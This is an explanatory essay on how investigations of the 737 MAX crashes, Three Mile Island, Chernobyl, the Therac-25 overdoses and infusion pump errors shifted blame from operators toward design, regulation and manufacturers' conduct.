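Some critics blamed the pilots much more than Muilenburg did. Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the House committee, argued that pilots trained in the United States would have coped. William Langewiesche, a writer and former professional pilot, argued in *The New York Times Magazine* in September 2019 that both crews lacked basic flying skill and that this mattered more than the flaws in MCAS.

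The Indonesian investigators did find fault with the Lion Air crew. Their final report, in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors. Several concerned MCAS, including its dependence on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the information missing from the manuals. Others concerned the miscalibrated sensor and the airline's poor record-keeping. The investigators also criticised how the crew flew the aircraft, used checklists and communicated, and noted that similar weaknesses had appeared in their training.

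The House report placed most of the responsibility on Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and on weak supervision by the FAA. One party's staff wrote it, and it concentrated on the aircraft's design and approval, so it isn't the best source on what the crews did. It is most useful for the internal documents it made public.

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was part of the probable cause but objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. In its view, the pilots could have recovered the aircraft if they had followed the emergency procedures of the time. They had left the engines near take-off power, so the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel. The French investigators, who had helped to read the flight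 recorders, also thought that the crew's actions and poor coordination had contributed, particularly before MCAS first activated.

These criticisms deserve weight, though the NTSB is an agency of the country that built and certified the MAX. The checklist for unreliable airspeed includes reducing power, which would have made the stabiliser easier to move. The Ethiopians and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopians blamed an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. Either way, a single faulty sensor should not have been enough to force the nose down repeatedly, and birds hit aircraft often enough that Boeing should have planned for it.

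Even if a skilled crew could have recovered both aircraft, Boeing had to design for the full range of pilots its customers employed. Only three MAX flights are known to have had a false MCAS activation, and two of them crashed. If one crew in a hundred failed to cope, the chance of losing at least two out of three would be about 1 in 3,400. The comparison is rough because two of the flights involved the same aircraft, and other crews may have handled false activations that went unreported. It still suggests that the FAA's analysts, who were more worried than Boeing, were too optimistic about how pilots would respond.

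The FAA allowed the MAX to return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and doesn't operate if they disagree significantly. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the column. The sensor alert works on every aircraft. Pilots also have to practise the relevant emergencies in a simulator before flying the MAX, a requirement Boeing had tried to spare its customers.

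## How did the blame for Three Mile Island and Chernobyl shift from operators to design?

The operators of a nuclear reactor know what it is doing only from their instruments. Operators made serious mistakes at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 and at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and early accounts of both accidents focused on those mistakes. An American commission explained within seven months how training, instruments and neglected warnings had contributed to the mistakes at Three Mile Island. A comparable explanation for Chernobyl took more than six years, and by then a court had sent the plant's managers to prison.

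### A light that showed only the command

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds, but reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown and needs cooling. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

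When a light on the control panel went out, the operators thought the valve had closed. The light responded only to the electrical command to close, and no instrument showed the valve's actual position. The plant had installed this light after the same valve stuck open a year earlier. The high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was another clue, but a valve there had been leaking for some time, so the operators were used to high readings. A written procedure called for closing a backup valve when the pipe got that hot, but the plant had kept running without closing it.

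The water level also misled the operators. No gauge measured the water in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds water with steam above it. The stuck valve was at the top of this tank. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so its level rose while the reactor was losing water.

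Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion they could lose control of the pressure and damage the pipes. Within another three minutes they had shut off one pump and cut the flow from the other, leaving less than a tenth of the original flow. The leak continued until a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested closing the backup valve. About half the core melted, though little radioactive material escaped. If the operators had left the emergency pumps alone, the core would have survived despite the stuck valve.

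### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor, like Three Mile Island's, was made by Babcock & Wilcox. The pressuriser level rose and the operators cut the emergency cooling, as the Three Mile Island crew later did. After about twenty minutes they worked out what was wrong and closed the backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and it suffered no damage. When two crews in different states make the same mistake, the cause is probably something they share, such as the manufacturer's instruments and guidance.

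That November, Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, proposed that the company tell its customers not to cut the emergency cooling in these circumstances. His colleague Bert Dunn repeated the advice in February 1978 and warned that the same events at full power could have uncovered the core. Staff who dealt with customers worried that the new instruction might overfill the pressuriser. In August they asked another department to settle the question. It had not replied when the valve stuck at Three Mile Island, and the operators there never received the advice.

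Others had noticed the problem too. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, had warned Babcock & Wilcox that the pressuriser level was a poor guide during a small leak. James Creswell, an inspector at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tried for months to get his superiors to take the events at Davis-Besse more seriously. He finally took his concerns to two of the agency's commissioners six days before the accident.

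### "People-related problems"

Two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate it, led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The Kemeny Commission could compel witnesses to testify, and it published its report, *The Need for Change*, at the end of October 1979. Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* gave its main conclusion. The commission used "people" to include those who built and regulated nuclear plants as well as those who ran them, although the phrase sounds like a verdict of operator error.

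The commission found that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It then asked why they had acted as they did. Babcock & Wilcox's training simulator had not been set up to show falling pressure with a rising pressuriser level. A candidate for an operator's licence could fail the questions on emergencies and still pass on the average mark. More than a hundred alarms went off in the control room in the first few minutes, and the operators couldn't silence the unimportant ones. The commission held the regulator, the plant's owner and Babcock & Wilcox responsible for these weaknesses, and thought an accident like this had been bound to happen eventually.

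Most of the blame at Three Mile Island moved to organisations, and only part of it to the hardware. The stuck valve may have been a fault in one unit. But the panel light showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position, and no gauge showed how much water was in the reactor. These were design defects, because even a careful crew would have had trouble telling that the valve was open.

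### Why boiling raised the power

The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a type that the Soviet Union built only in its own republics, according to OECD NEA's *Chernobyl*. Foreign regulators therefore never had to decide whether to license one. Most of the design details below come from *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, in which safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised their 1986 report.

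In a reactor, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons that can split other atoms. Power is steady when each split causes, on average, exactly one more. If that average is *k*, the *reactivity* is (*k* − 1)/*k*, which is zero at steady power and positive when power is rising. A small fraction of the neutrons, β, emerges seconds late, which gives the control system time to act. If the reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply within a second.

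In most power reactors, water cools the fuel and slows the neutrons, and slower neutrons are better at splitting atoms. If the water boils away, the reaction weakens. The RBMK used graphite to slow its neutrons, so water affected the reaction mainly by absorbing some of them. When water turned to steam, more neutrons remained to split atoms, which raised the power and produced more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids", and a reactor in which more steam increases reactivity has a *positive void coefficient*.

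The RBMK's design documents gave the void coefficient as negative. That was true of a reactor with fresh fuel, but measurements at working RBMKs from 1973 onwards showed it becoming strongly positive as the fuel aged and the staff removed the extra absorbers fitted at the start. Losing all the cooling water would then add four to five β of reactivity. The designers had accepted a high coefficient to get more energy from each load of fuel.

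### How the shutdown button could raise the power

Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, lowering them into the core to reduce power and raising them to increase it. The *operating reactivity margin* is the absorbing capacity still in the core, expressed as an equivalent number of standard rods. The rules at Chernobyl required a margin of at least 26 rods in normal running and an immediate shutdown at 15. Operators thought the margin was for keeping power even across a very large core. Nobody had told them that a low margin also made the void coefficient worse and could stop the emergency shutdown from working. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure, and no alarm sounded when the margin fell too low.

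The rods had a further defect, which came from the length of graphite hanging below the absorbing section of each main rod. When a rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod moved down, graphite replaced the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorbing section arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in. This hardly mattered when only a few rods were lowered. Later calculations showed that an emergency shutdown quickly reduced reactivity with a margin of about 30 rods, but increased it for the first eight seconds with a margin of seven.

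On the night of 25 April 1986, the operators at Chernobyl were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down after a loss of electricity. The plant should have run this test before the reactor entered service in 1983. The controller of the Kiev grid needed the electricity that afternoon and had the test postponed, so it fell to the night shift. The operators meant to hold the reactor's power at 700 megawatts or more, but at 00:28 it dropped to about 30. Xenon, a neutron-absorbing by-product of the reaction, was building up and holding the power down. The operators raised more control rods to compensate but could get back only to 200 megawatts, about 6 per cent of full power, and they still went ahead with the test.

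The test began at 01:23:04. Thirty-six seconds later an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within another ten seconds the reactor was breaking apart. Engineers later calculated from data recorded just before the test that the margin had been eight rods, a figure the operators did not have. Investigators never established why the operator pressed the button, and the instruments recorded nothing that would have required it. Two workers died that night and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

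### Two reports by the same advisers

In August 1986 a Soviet delegation presented its findings to an international meeting in Vienna. Its report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), attributed the disaster mainly to "an extremely improbable combination of violations of instructions and operating rules". The delegation disclosed the positive void coefficient but not the effect of the graphite attached to the control rods. The IAEA's advisers relied on this evidence for their *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986), but in INSAG-7 they changed their minds about most of the alleged violations.

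| Issue | INSAG-1 | INSAG-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Running below 700 megawatts | The rules forbade it | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Fall in power to 30 megawatts | The operator made an error | The cause is unknown, and there may have been no operator error |
| Switching off the emergency cooling | This broke the rules | The chief engineer could and did approve it, and it did not affect the accident |
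| Blocking the automatic shutdown triggered by stopping the turbines | This shutdown would have saved the reactor | The rules required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
| Protection against low water in the steam drums | The operators disabled it | A second level of protection stayed on throughout |
| Low reactivity margin | This broke the rules | It did, and it was far more dangerous than INSAG-1 had indicated |
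| Graphite on the control rods | The advisers did not know of the effect | It was probably decisive |

Even in 1986, the advisers did not blame only the operators. Their first recommendation was that plants should be as invulnerable as possible to operator error and deliberate rule-breaking. But they found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not look for alternatives, although they had no evidence to judge whether the rules the operators had supposedly broken suited the reactor.

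The explanation also suited nuclear companies elsewhere. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, Western specialists reassured the public by pointing out how different their own reactors were, while also endorsing the Soviet emphasis on human error. These arguments don't fit together well, because if Western reactors were safer by design, the design of the RBMK must have mattered.

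### The trial

In July 1987 a court in the town of Chernobyl tried six men. The plant's director, its chief engineer and Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, each received ten years. The other three received shorter sentences. Reporters could attend only the opening and the verdict. Prosecutors had moved the question of the designers' responsibility into a separate case, which never came to trial.

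Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect of the graphite at a conference in Vienna that began two months after the verdict. Western analysts had already suggested it publicly, because the void coefficient alone did not seem to explain such a rapid rise in power.

### Leningrad, Ignalina and the 1991 commission

In February 1990 the Soviet nuclear regulator asked a group of engineers led by Nikolai Shteynberg to re-examine the causes of the Chernobyl accident. Their report, completed in 1991, takes up much of INSAG-7. They found that the reactor's design violated nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations, including the requirement that the emergency system stop the reaction quickly and reliably. They also cited a psychological study that found the plant's staff no better or worse than staff at other Soviet nuclear plants. This made it hard to argue that Chernobyl's crew had been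 unusually reckless.

The commission also found that Soviet engineers had known about the main defects for years. In November 1975, fuel damage at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, released radioactive material. Officials blamed a manufacturing fault in one fuel channel. But specialists who reviewed the reactor's safety the following year recommended studying whether its emergency system acted fast enough, and some at the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, wanted to add a faster one. The operators at Chernobyl never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

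In late 1983, engineers starting up a new RBMK reactor at Ignalina, in Lithuania, discovered that inserting the control rods could increase reactivity. Engineers measured the same effect while starting up the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The chief designer told the other plants about the problem and proposed limiting how many rods operators could raise completely. The limit was never added to the operating instructions, apparently because many specialists thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. It might not have been enough anyway, since it would still have allowed a margin of only three to five rods.

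*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the lessons of past disasters, cites Chernobyl and Three Mile Island as disasters whose hazards people had known about but not acted on. This is broadly right, but in both cases the people who knew were engineers, not the operators who needed to know. Even the Soviet designers may not have grasped the full danger, since the commission found no sign that they had calculated the defect's worst-case effects.

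Shteynberg's commission was not entirely neutral. He had worked at Chernobyl and became its chief engineer after the accident, so he had some reason to defend its staff. The institute that designed the reactor had the opposite interest, and it calculated that the rods alone would not have produced enough power to damage the fuel. The commission distrusted the institute's methods and noted that small changes in the starting assumptions gave very different results. The IAEA's advisers took no firm position on what had finally set off the explosion, but they thought the rod defect needed correcting even if something else had destroyed the reactor first, because the defect could have caused such an accident.

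### What INSAG-7 still held against the operators

The advisers wrote in INSAG-7 that the human factor was still a major element in the accident, and that "critical actions of the operators were most ill judged". The operators had run the reactor below the permitted margin that night and for several hours the previous morning. They had raised so many rods that an emergency shutdown would have been too weak even with well-designed rods. They had also left the emergency cooling off for about eleven hours, which had no effect on the accident but showed how lightly they took safety systems.

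The advisers' harshest criticism was that the staff had changed the test on the spot. When the operators could not get back to 700 megawatts, they should have stopped and had someone assess the new conditions. That criticism seems fair, because the operators didn't need to know about graphite or void coefficients to see that the reactor was not in the state the test required.

The low margin is harder to judge. The operators broke a rule they knew, but they had not been told why it mattered. The rule required an immediate shutdown at 15 rods, but following it late might not have saved them, because according to the Soviet commission, any attempt to shut the reactor down from about 00:30 would probably have damaged the core. The commission also described how the same danger could have arisen without anyone breaking a rule. If the automatic system had cut the power of a reactor running with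 the normal margin of 26 rods, xenon could have reduced the margin to below 15 within about an hour, and shutting down could then have had a similar result.

Dyatlov thought the revision was still unfair. In Nuclear Engineering International, he denied that the high flow of cooling water had caused boiling to start at the very bottom of the core, and said he had written to the head of the IAEA about this error in 1987. He was defending his own conduct, but the Soviet commission's reconstruction partly supports him, because it showed steam only in the upper part of the core just before the test.

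### Seven months and six years

The Kemeny Commission could question Babcock & Wilcox's engineers under oath and examine the company's internal correspondence, including Dunn's warning. INSAG-1 had to rely on what the Soviet delegation chose to disclose. This difference is a good argument for independent inquiries, but even an open inquiry did not persuade everyone. Babcock & Wilcox blamed the operators of Three Mile Island, including in a lawsuit that the plant's owner brought over the warnings it had never received. Shteynberg's commission was too generous in believing that the reactor's designers had not tried to blame them.

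Soviet engineers identified the defect almost at once. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute wrote to its director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the reactor's design had caused the accident, not the operators' actions. He soon sent the same explanation to the country's leaders. At the end of May, experts from the Ministry of Power also named the control rods and the void coefficient as causes, along with the operators' violation of the margin. But in June Aleksandrov chaired two meetings of the council that reviewed the evidence, and the council blamed the accident entirely on the operators. His institute had been responsible for the science behind the reactor, so he was helping to judge its work.

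INSAG-7 appeared in November 1992, six years and seven months after the accident and nearly nine years after engineers had measured the rod effect at Ignalina. The authorities began correcting the design much sooner, more than a year before the court sentenced Dyatlov. Within about six weeks of the explosion, they had announced that RBMKs would get extra absorbers and a minimum margin of 30 rods, and that their rods would no longer rise to the position from which the graphite was most dangerous.

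## Why did the Therac-25 keep overdosing patients?

Between June 1985 and January 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients at four clinics. Its software had at least two dangerous faults, and it lacked the hardware that would have made them harmless. Unlike the explosion at Chernobyl, a radiation overdose could be denied, because it leaves no wreckage and can at first look like an ordinary side effect of treatment. Clinics kept using the machine because its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), repeatedly told them that an overdose was impossible.

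*The Loose Ascription of "Human Error"*, a teaching note on the case, cautions against explaining the accidents as human error. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from regulators' files and lawsuits in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, and in their account the company, AECL, does not blame an operator for any of the six accidents. It behaved more like the cigarette companies, which denied that their product had done the harm.

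### A turntable and a missing interlock

The Therac-25 offered two kinds of treatment. For shallow tumours, it used a weak electron beam, which magnets swept back and forth to spread the dose. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays. A cone-shaped filter then evened out the X-rays and absorbed much of their energy. A turntable rotated the right equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. Its third position held only a mirror and a light, which the operator used for aiming. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, a concentrated stream of electrons could hit the patient.

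The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL left many of them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. One programmer had written the software over several years, reusing parts from earlier machines. AECL analysed the machine's safety in 1983. It assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any that remained out of the calculation. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no reason for that figure.

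### Six overdoses

A typical treatment delivers about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. The Therac-25 patients received far more than 500 rads, but only to a small area. The doses below are estimates, because clinics that later simulated the faults got very different results.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose in rads | AECL's response |
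|---|---|---:|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000 | Told the clinic's physicist that the failure he suspected was impossible |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Suspected a faulty microswitch and modified the machines |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Ruled out both a malfunction and operator error |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Said an overdose was impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
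| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Could not reproduce the fault until the clinic explained how |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Checked the hardware for a week, then found a second software fault |

The woman in Marietta felt a red-hot sensation and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this wasn't possible. Her cancer specialist at first attributed the redness to her disease or a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her back for more treatment. Tim Still, the clinic's physicist, asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and three days later its engineers said it could not. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994) reports Still's claim that after he mentioned the incident to colleagues, AECL phoned to warn him that such talk was libel unless he had proof. This is Still's account alone, and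 AECL declined to be interviewed for the article.

In Hamilton, AECL did accept that something had gone wrong. Its engineers couldn't reproduce the failure, but they suspected one of the three microswitches that told the computer where the turntable was. They found that a fault in one switch could give the computer an ambiguous position. After fixing this, AECL told hospitals that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. AECL had asked users to check the turntable by eye, but its letter to American clinics didn't mention that a patient had been injured.

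Three months after the modifications, a patient in Yakima developed red stripes on her hip. The staff wondered whether the stripes matched the slots in a tray used for blocking radiation, but they had already thrown the tray away. When they learned that she slept with a heating pad, they X-rayed it and found that its wires did not match the stripes. They also asked AECL, which replied on 24 February 1986 that neither "any malfunction of the Therac-25" nor "any operator error" could have caused the damage. AECL gave two pages of technical reasons and added that there had apparently been no similar damage to other patients. The company certainly knew about Hamilton by then. Rose suggests that it may have meant damage in the same striped pattern, which would make the statement literally true but misleading.

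The clinic recorded the cause as unknown. Its physicist later explained that after such a large improvement in safety, the staff "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction". They would have had more reason for doubt if AECL had told them that its figure for the improvement came from repairing a fault it only suspected. Leveson and Turner think AECL may have combined the failure rate of a microswitch with those of other safeguards. Even if that calculation was right about the switches, it would be worthless if the fault was in the software.

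AECL's letter cleared Yakima's operators, but this did not protect the next patient. A manufacturer can hide a defect without blaming anyone, because staff who believe no overdose happened have no reason to look for a cause.

### How operators learned to press "proceed"

The machine gave its operators little useful information. Some error messages were just the word "Malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual didn't explain. Serious errors required a complete reset, but the machine only paused for errors it treated as minor, and the operator could resume by pressing "P" for "proceed" up to five times in a row.

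The Therac-25 often paused treatment and displayed a malfunction message. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She also thought an overdose was virtually impossible because her instructors had told her there were "so many safety mechanisms," and each harmless pause reinforced that belief.

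In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed "P", which was standard practice. She did this four times, and each time the machine displayed "no dose" again. A technician who came afterwards found nothing wrong with the machine.

On 21 March 1986 an operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, an easy slip because most patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other values. AECL had added the return-key shortcut after operators complained that entering a prescription took too long. The screen displayed "verified" and "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

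The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54" and indicated that it had delivered 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. She pressed "P" to proceed. On the other side of a shielded wall, the patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second dose hit him. The intercom was broken and the video monitor was unplugged, so the operator learned of this only when he pounded on the door. A sheet attached to the machine described Malfunction 54 as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant the dose had been either too high or too low. The intense beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured the dose, so the machine registered an enormous overdose as an underdose.

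Leveson and Turner's description of the interface as "a side issue" in the accidents fits the first dose in Tyler better than the second. The patient received the first dose before any message appeared, but he would have escaped the second if the machine had required a full reset. *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), a medical physicist's account of an accident that killed two patients, lists the obscure message and the failure to shut down permanently as causes alongside the software bugs. Canadian regulators had asked AECL in November 1985 to make the machine end treatment after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead reduced the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three.

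### Reproducing Malfunction 54

Two AECL engineers tested the Tyler machine for a day and couldn't produce a Malfunction 54. One reportedly said that the Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, recalled that AECL staff told him they knew of no other overdoses. The company suggested an electrical problem, but an independent engineering firm found that the machine didn't seem capable of giving anyone a shock. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April.

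Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient and got the same message. This time the intercom was working, and she heard him moaning. He died three weeks later. The first Tyler patient's overdose had paralysed both his legs and one arm, and he died five months after the accident.

Hager took the machine out of service at once. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and according to Rose, they stayed at the console that Friday night and retyped the prescription for hours. They eventually discovered that the fault appeared only when the operator corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within a few seconds, which an experienced operator could do. Hager needed some practice to type fast enough to produce it at will. His instructions, *How to Produce a Malfunction 54 on a Therac-25 Linear Accelerator*, list each keystroke and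 end with a dose of about 25,000 rads in less than two seconds.

An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he couldn't reproduce the error. Hager explained that the engineer had to type quickly, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads. The earlier tests had failed to reproduce the error because an engineer testing a machine has no reason to hurry. Hager might not have found the fault if the hospital had dismissed the operator after the first accident, or if she had been too afraid of blame to describe what she did.

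### The eight-second gap

Hager and the operator had found a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the timing of tasks that run at the same time. When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, the software treated the prescription as complete. One task looked up the beam settings for the chosen treatment and began adjusting a set of magnets, which took about eight seconds. The software should have checked for changes throughout that time. But it turned this check off after the first of several short delays, so it missed any later change that the operator finished within the eight seconds.

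Meanwhile, another task read the corrected prescription and moved the turntable to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The operator saw the correct prescription on the screen, and the software never compared the turntable's position with the beam's strength.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week and then not again for months. After the Tyler accidents, Borger found that unusual ways of editing the prescription set off the error. Separate circuits on the Therac-20 prevented the beam from turning on when this happened, so the error was a nuisance but did not injure patients.

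Comparing the Therac-20 with the Therac-25 is as useful as comparing the wartime bombers with the C-47, because operators made editing mistakes on both Therac machines but only the Therac-25 injured patients. The Therac-20's hardware safeguards also hid the software error, so AECL could reuse the software without realising that the hardware had been making up for its faults.

Two later studies used mathematical models of the Therac-25 to test its robustness, meaning whether it stays safe when the operator departs from the expected sequence of actions. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (2023) found that the Therac-20 was strictly more robust than the Therac-25, and that a change to the Therac-25's software made the two equally robust. *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations* (2026) found that the Therac-25 could tolerate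 repeated presses of the enter key but not a second choice of treatment mode. Both studies modelled a fault that Hager had already found, so they don't show that such tools would have caught it in 1985. The real machine also had another software fault, which fixing the first would not have removed.

### The counter that returned to zero

On 15 April 1986, AECL told users to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its switch contacts open. The FDA objected that the letter didn't describe the defect or the danger, and on 2 May it declared the Therac-25 defective. Clinics kept using the machine while AECL and the FDA spent months negotiating a plan to correct it. Gordon Symonds, a Canadian regulator, told Rose that withdrawing the machine would have meant denying patients treatment.

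In January 1987 an operator in Yakima moved the turntable to the mirror position to check a patient's alignment. Before treatment, the software was supposed to confirm that the turntable had moved back. It ran this check only when a certain variable was not zero. The programmer had written the set-up routine to add one to this variable each time it ran, which was several hundred times per treatment. The variable was a single byte and could not exceed 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check.

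If the operator gave the "set" command at that moment, the full beam could come on with the mirror still in place. After a pause, the operator pressed "P", and the patient received about a hundred times the 86 rads he should have received in total. He died that April from complications related to the overdose, though he also had terminal cancer. AECL corrected the fault by setting the variable to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

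Rose attributes the Hamilton accident and the first Yakima accident to this counter as well. Leveson and Turner think software probably caused the Hamilton overdose, because the machine's behaviour and the injury resembled those in Yakima, but they find no way to determine which error caused any of the first three accidents. Their conclusion is safer because AECL never reproduced the failures and the Marietta clinic had no printout of the treatment.

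### Hardware after all

In February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that clinics stop using the Therac-25 for routine treatment. The request came 20 months after the Marietta overdose and nine months after the FDA first declared the machine defective. The agency no longer thought that correcting individual software errors was enough. AECL added a device to measure the turntable's position independently, as a consultant for the Hamilton clinic had recommended in September 1985. It also added a circuit to stop the beam after a single excessive pulse.

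David Judd, the physicist at Yakima, then tried to cause another accident. He and an AECL representative disconnected safety mechanisms one by one, reactivated the cursor-up key and reloaded the old software. According to Rose, a monitor that measured each pulse still shut the machine down. The test couldn't cover every fault, but it suggests that a hardware interlock could have prevented the Tyler overdoses even if nobody had found the software error.

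Leveson's *Medical Devices* points out that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software remains incomplete. Leveson was also an expert witness in two of the lawsuits. In 1994, AECL complained that the account she wrote with Turner was inaccurate in places and gave the company too little credit for responding quickly, but it declined to name any errors. AECL may have been quick to send engineers to Hamilton and Tyler, but its reply to Yakima is much harder to defend.

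In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the overdoses, Leveson (2017) writes that operators in some later radiotherapy accidents could not see or react to error messages, and that the accidents "were then blamed on the operators" instead of the design. Leveson has studied such accidents for decades, but she doesn't name these cases or estimate how common they are. She objects that a maker can't rely on operators to catch a machine's errors without giving them a way to detect those errors. In Tyler, the operator's only working source of information about the dose was a display that showed an underdose.

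## How did infusion pump errors come to be seen as a design problem?

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a controlled rate. As with the Therac-25, the operator types in the treatment, and one wrong number can be fatal. If the pump worked as its maker intended, a technician who tests it after a death finds nothing wrong, and the nurse who typed the number gets the blame. That began to change when researchers showed that the way pumps, labels and drug orders presented numbers affected how often nurses got them wrong.

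On some pumps, nurses enter a rate in millilitres per hour, which they may have to calculate from the doctor's order. On others, they enter the dose and the drug's concentration, and the pump calculates the volume. A nurse can therefore cause an overdose by entering too high a rate on the first kind of pump or too low a concentration on the second.

### 28.8 instead of 1.2

Denise Melanson, a 43-year-old teacher's assistant, was being treated for cancer of the nasal passage at the Cross Cancer Institute in Edmonton, Canada, according to Medical News Today. On 31 July 2006 a nurse gave her a portable pump that was supposed to deliver the drug fluorouracil over four days. It emptied the bag in about four hours. There was no antidote, and she died on 22 August.

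The cancer centre asked a non-profit organisation to investigate, and ISMP Canada's *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) reconstructs the calculation. The doctor had ordered 5,250 milligrams over four days, and each millilitre in the bag contained 45.57 milligrams. The correct rate was therefore

5,250 ÷ 4 days ÷ 24 hours ÷ 45.57 = 1.2 millilitres per hour.

The nurse left out the division by 24 and got 28.8, the volume for a whole day. A second nurse checked and approved the calculation and the pump settings. Several weaknesses made the mistake easier to make or harder to notice.

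| Part of the process | Weakness | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's order | It gave the total dose but no hourly rate | The nurse had to work out the rate |
| Calculation | It took three divisions, and nobody had to make a rough estimate as well | Leaving out a step produced a believable number |
| Label on the bag | It printed the daily volume, 28.8, ahead of the hourly rate, which was in brackets | The wrong answer matched a number on the label |
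| Second check | The second nurse was on the way to another task, couldn't find a calculator and used scrap paper | The check repeated the mistake |
| Pump | It had no upper limit for the drug and did not display how long the infusion would last | It accepted 28.8 without a warning |

The first nurse had never given a four-day infusion of fluorouracil, and 28.8 millilitres an hour was an ordinary rate for other drugs at the clinic. Still, either nurse could have caught the mistake by asking how long the bag would last at that rate.

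Only one row of the table concerns the pump, and ISMP Canada ranked the order, the calculation and the label above it, so most of the bad design was the cancer centre's own. As part of their method, the investigators also assumed from the start that anyone in the same circumstances would have done the same, so their list of causes isn't evidence that the nurses were careful.

### Trying the pump on other nurses

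ISMP Canada got better evidence from a test it ran that November at a cancer clinic in Ontario. Nurses who had used similar pumps, but not this model, programmed the pump from a fluorouracil label. In three of the five trials, the nurse entered wrong data. One noticed her mistake and corrected it. In another trial, the pump rejected the number as too low.

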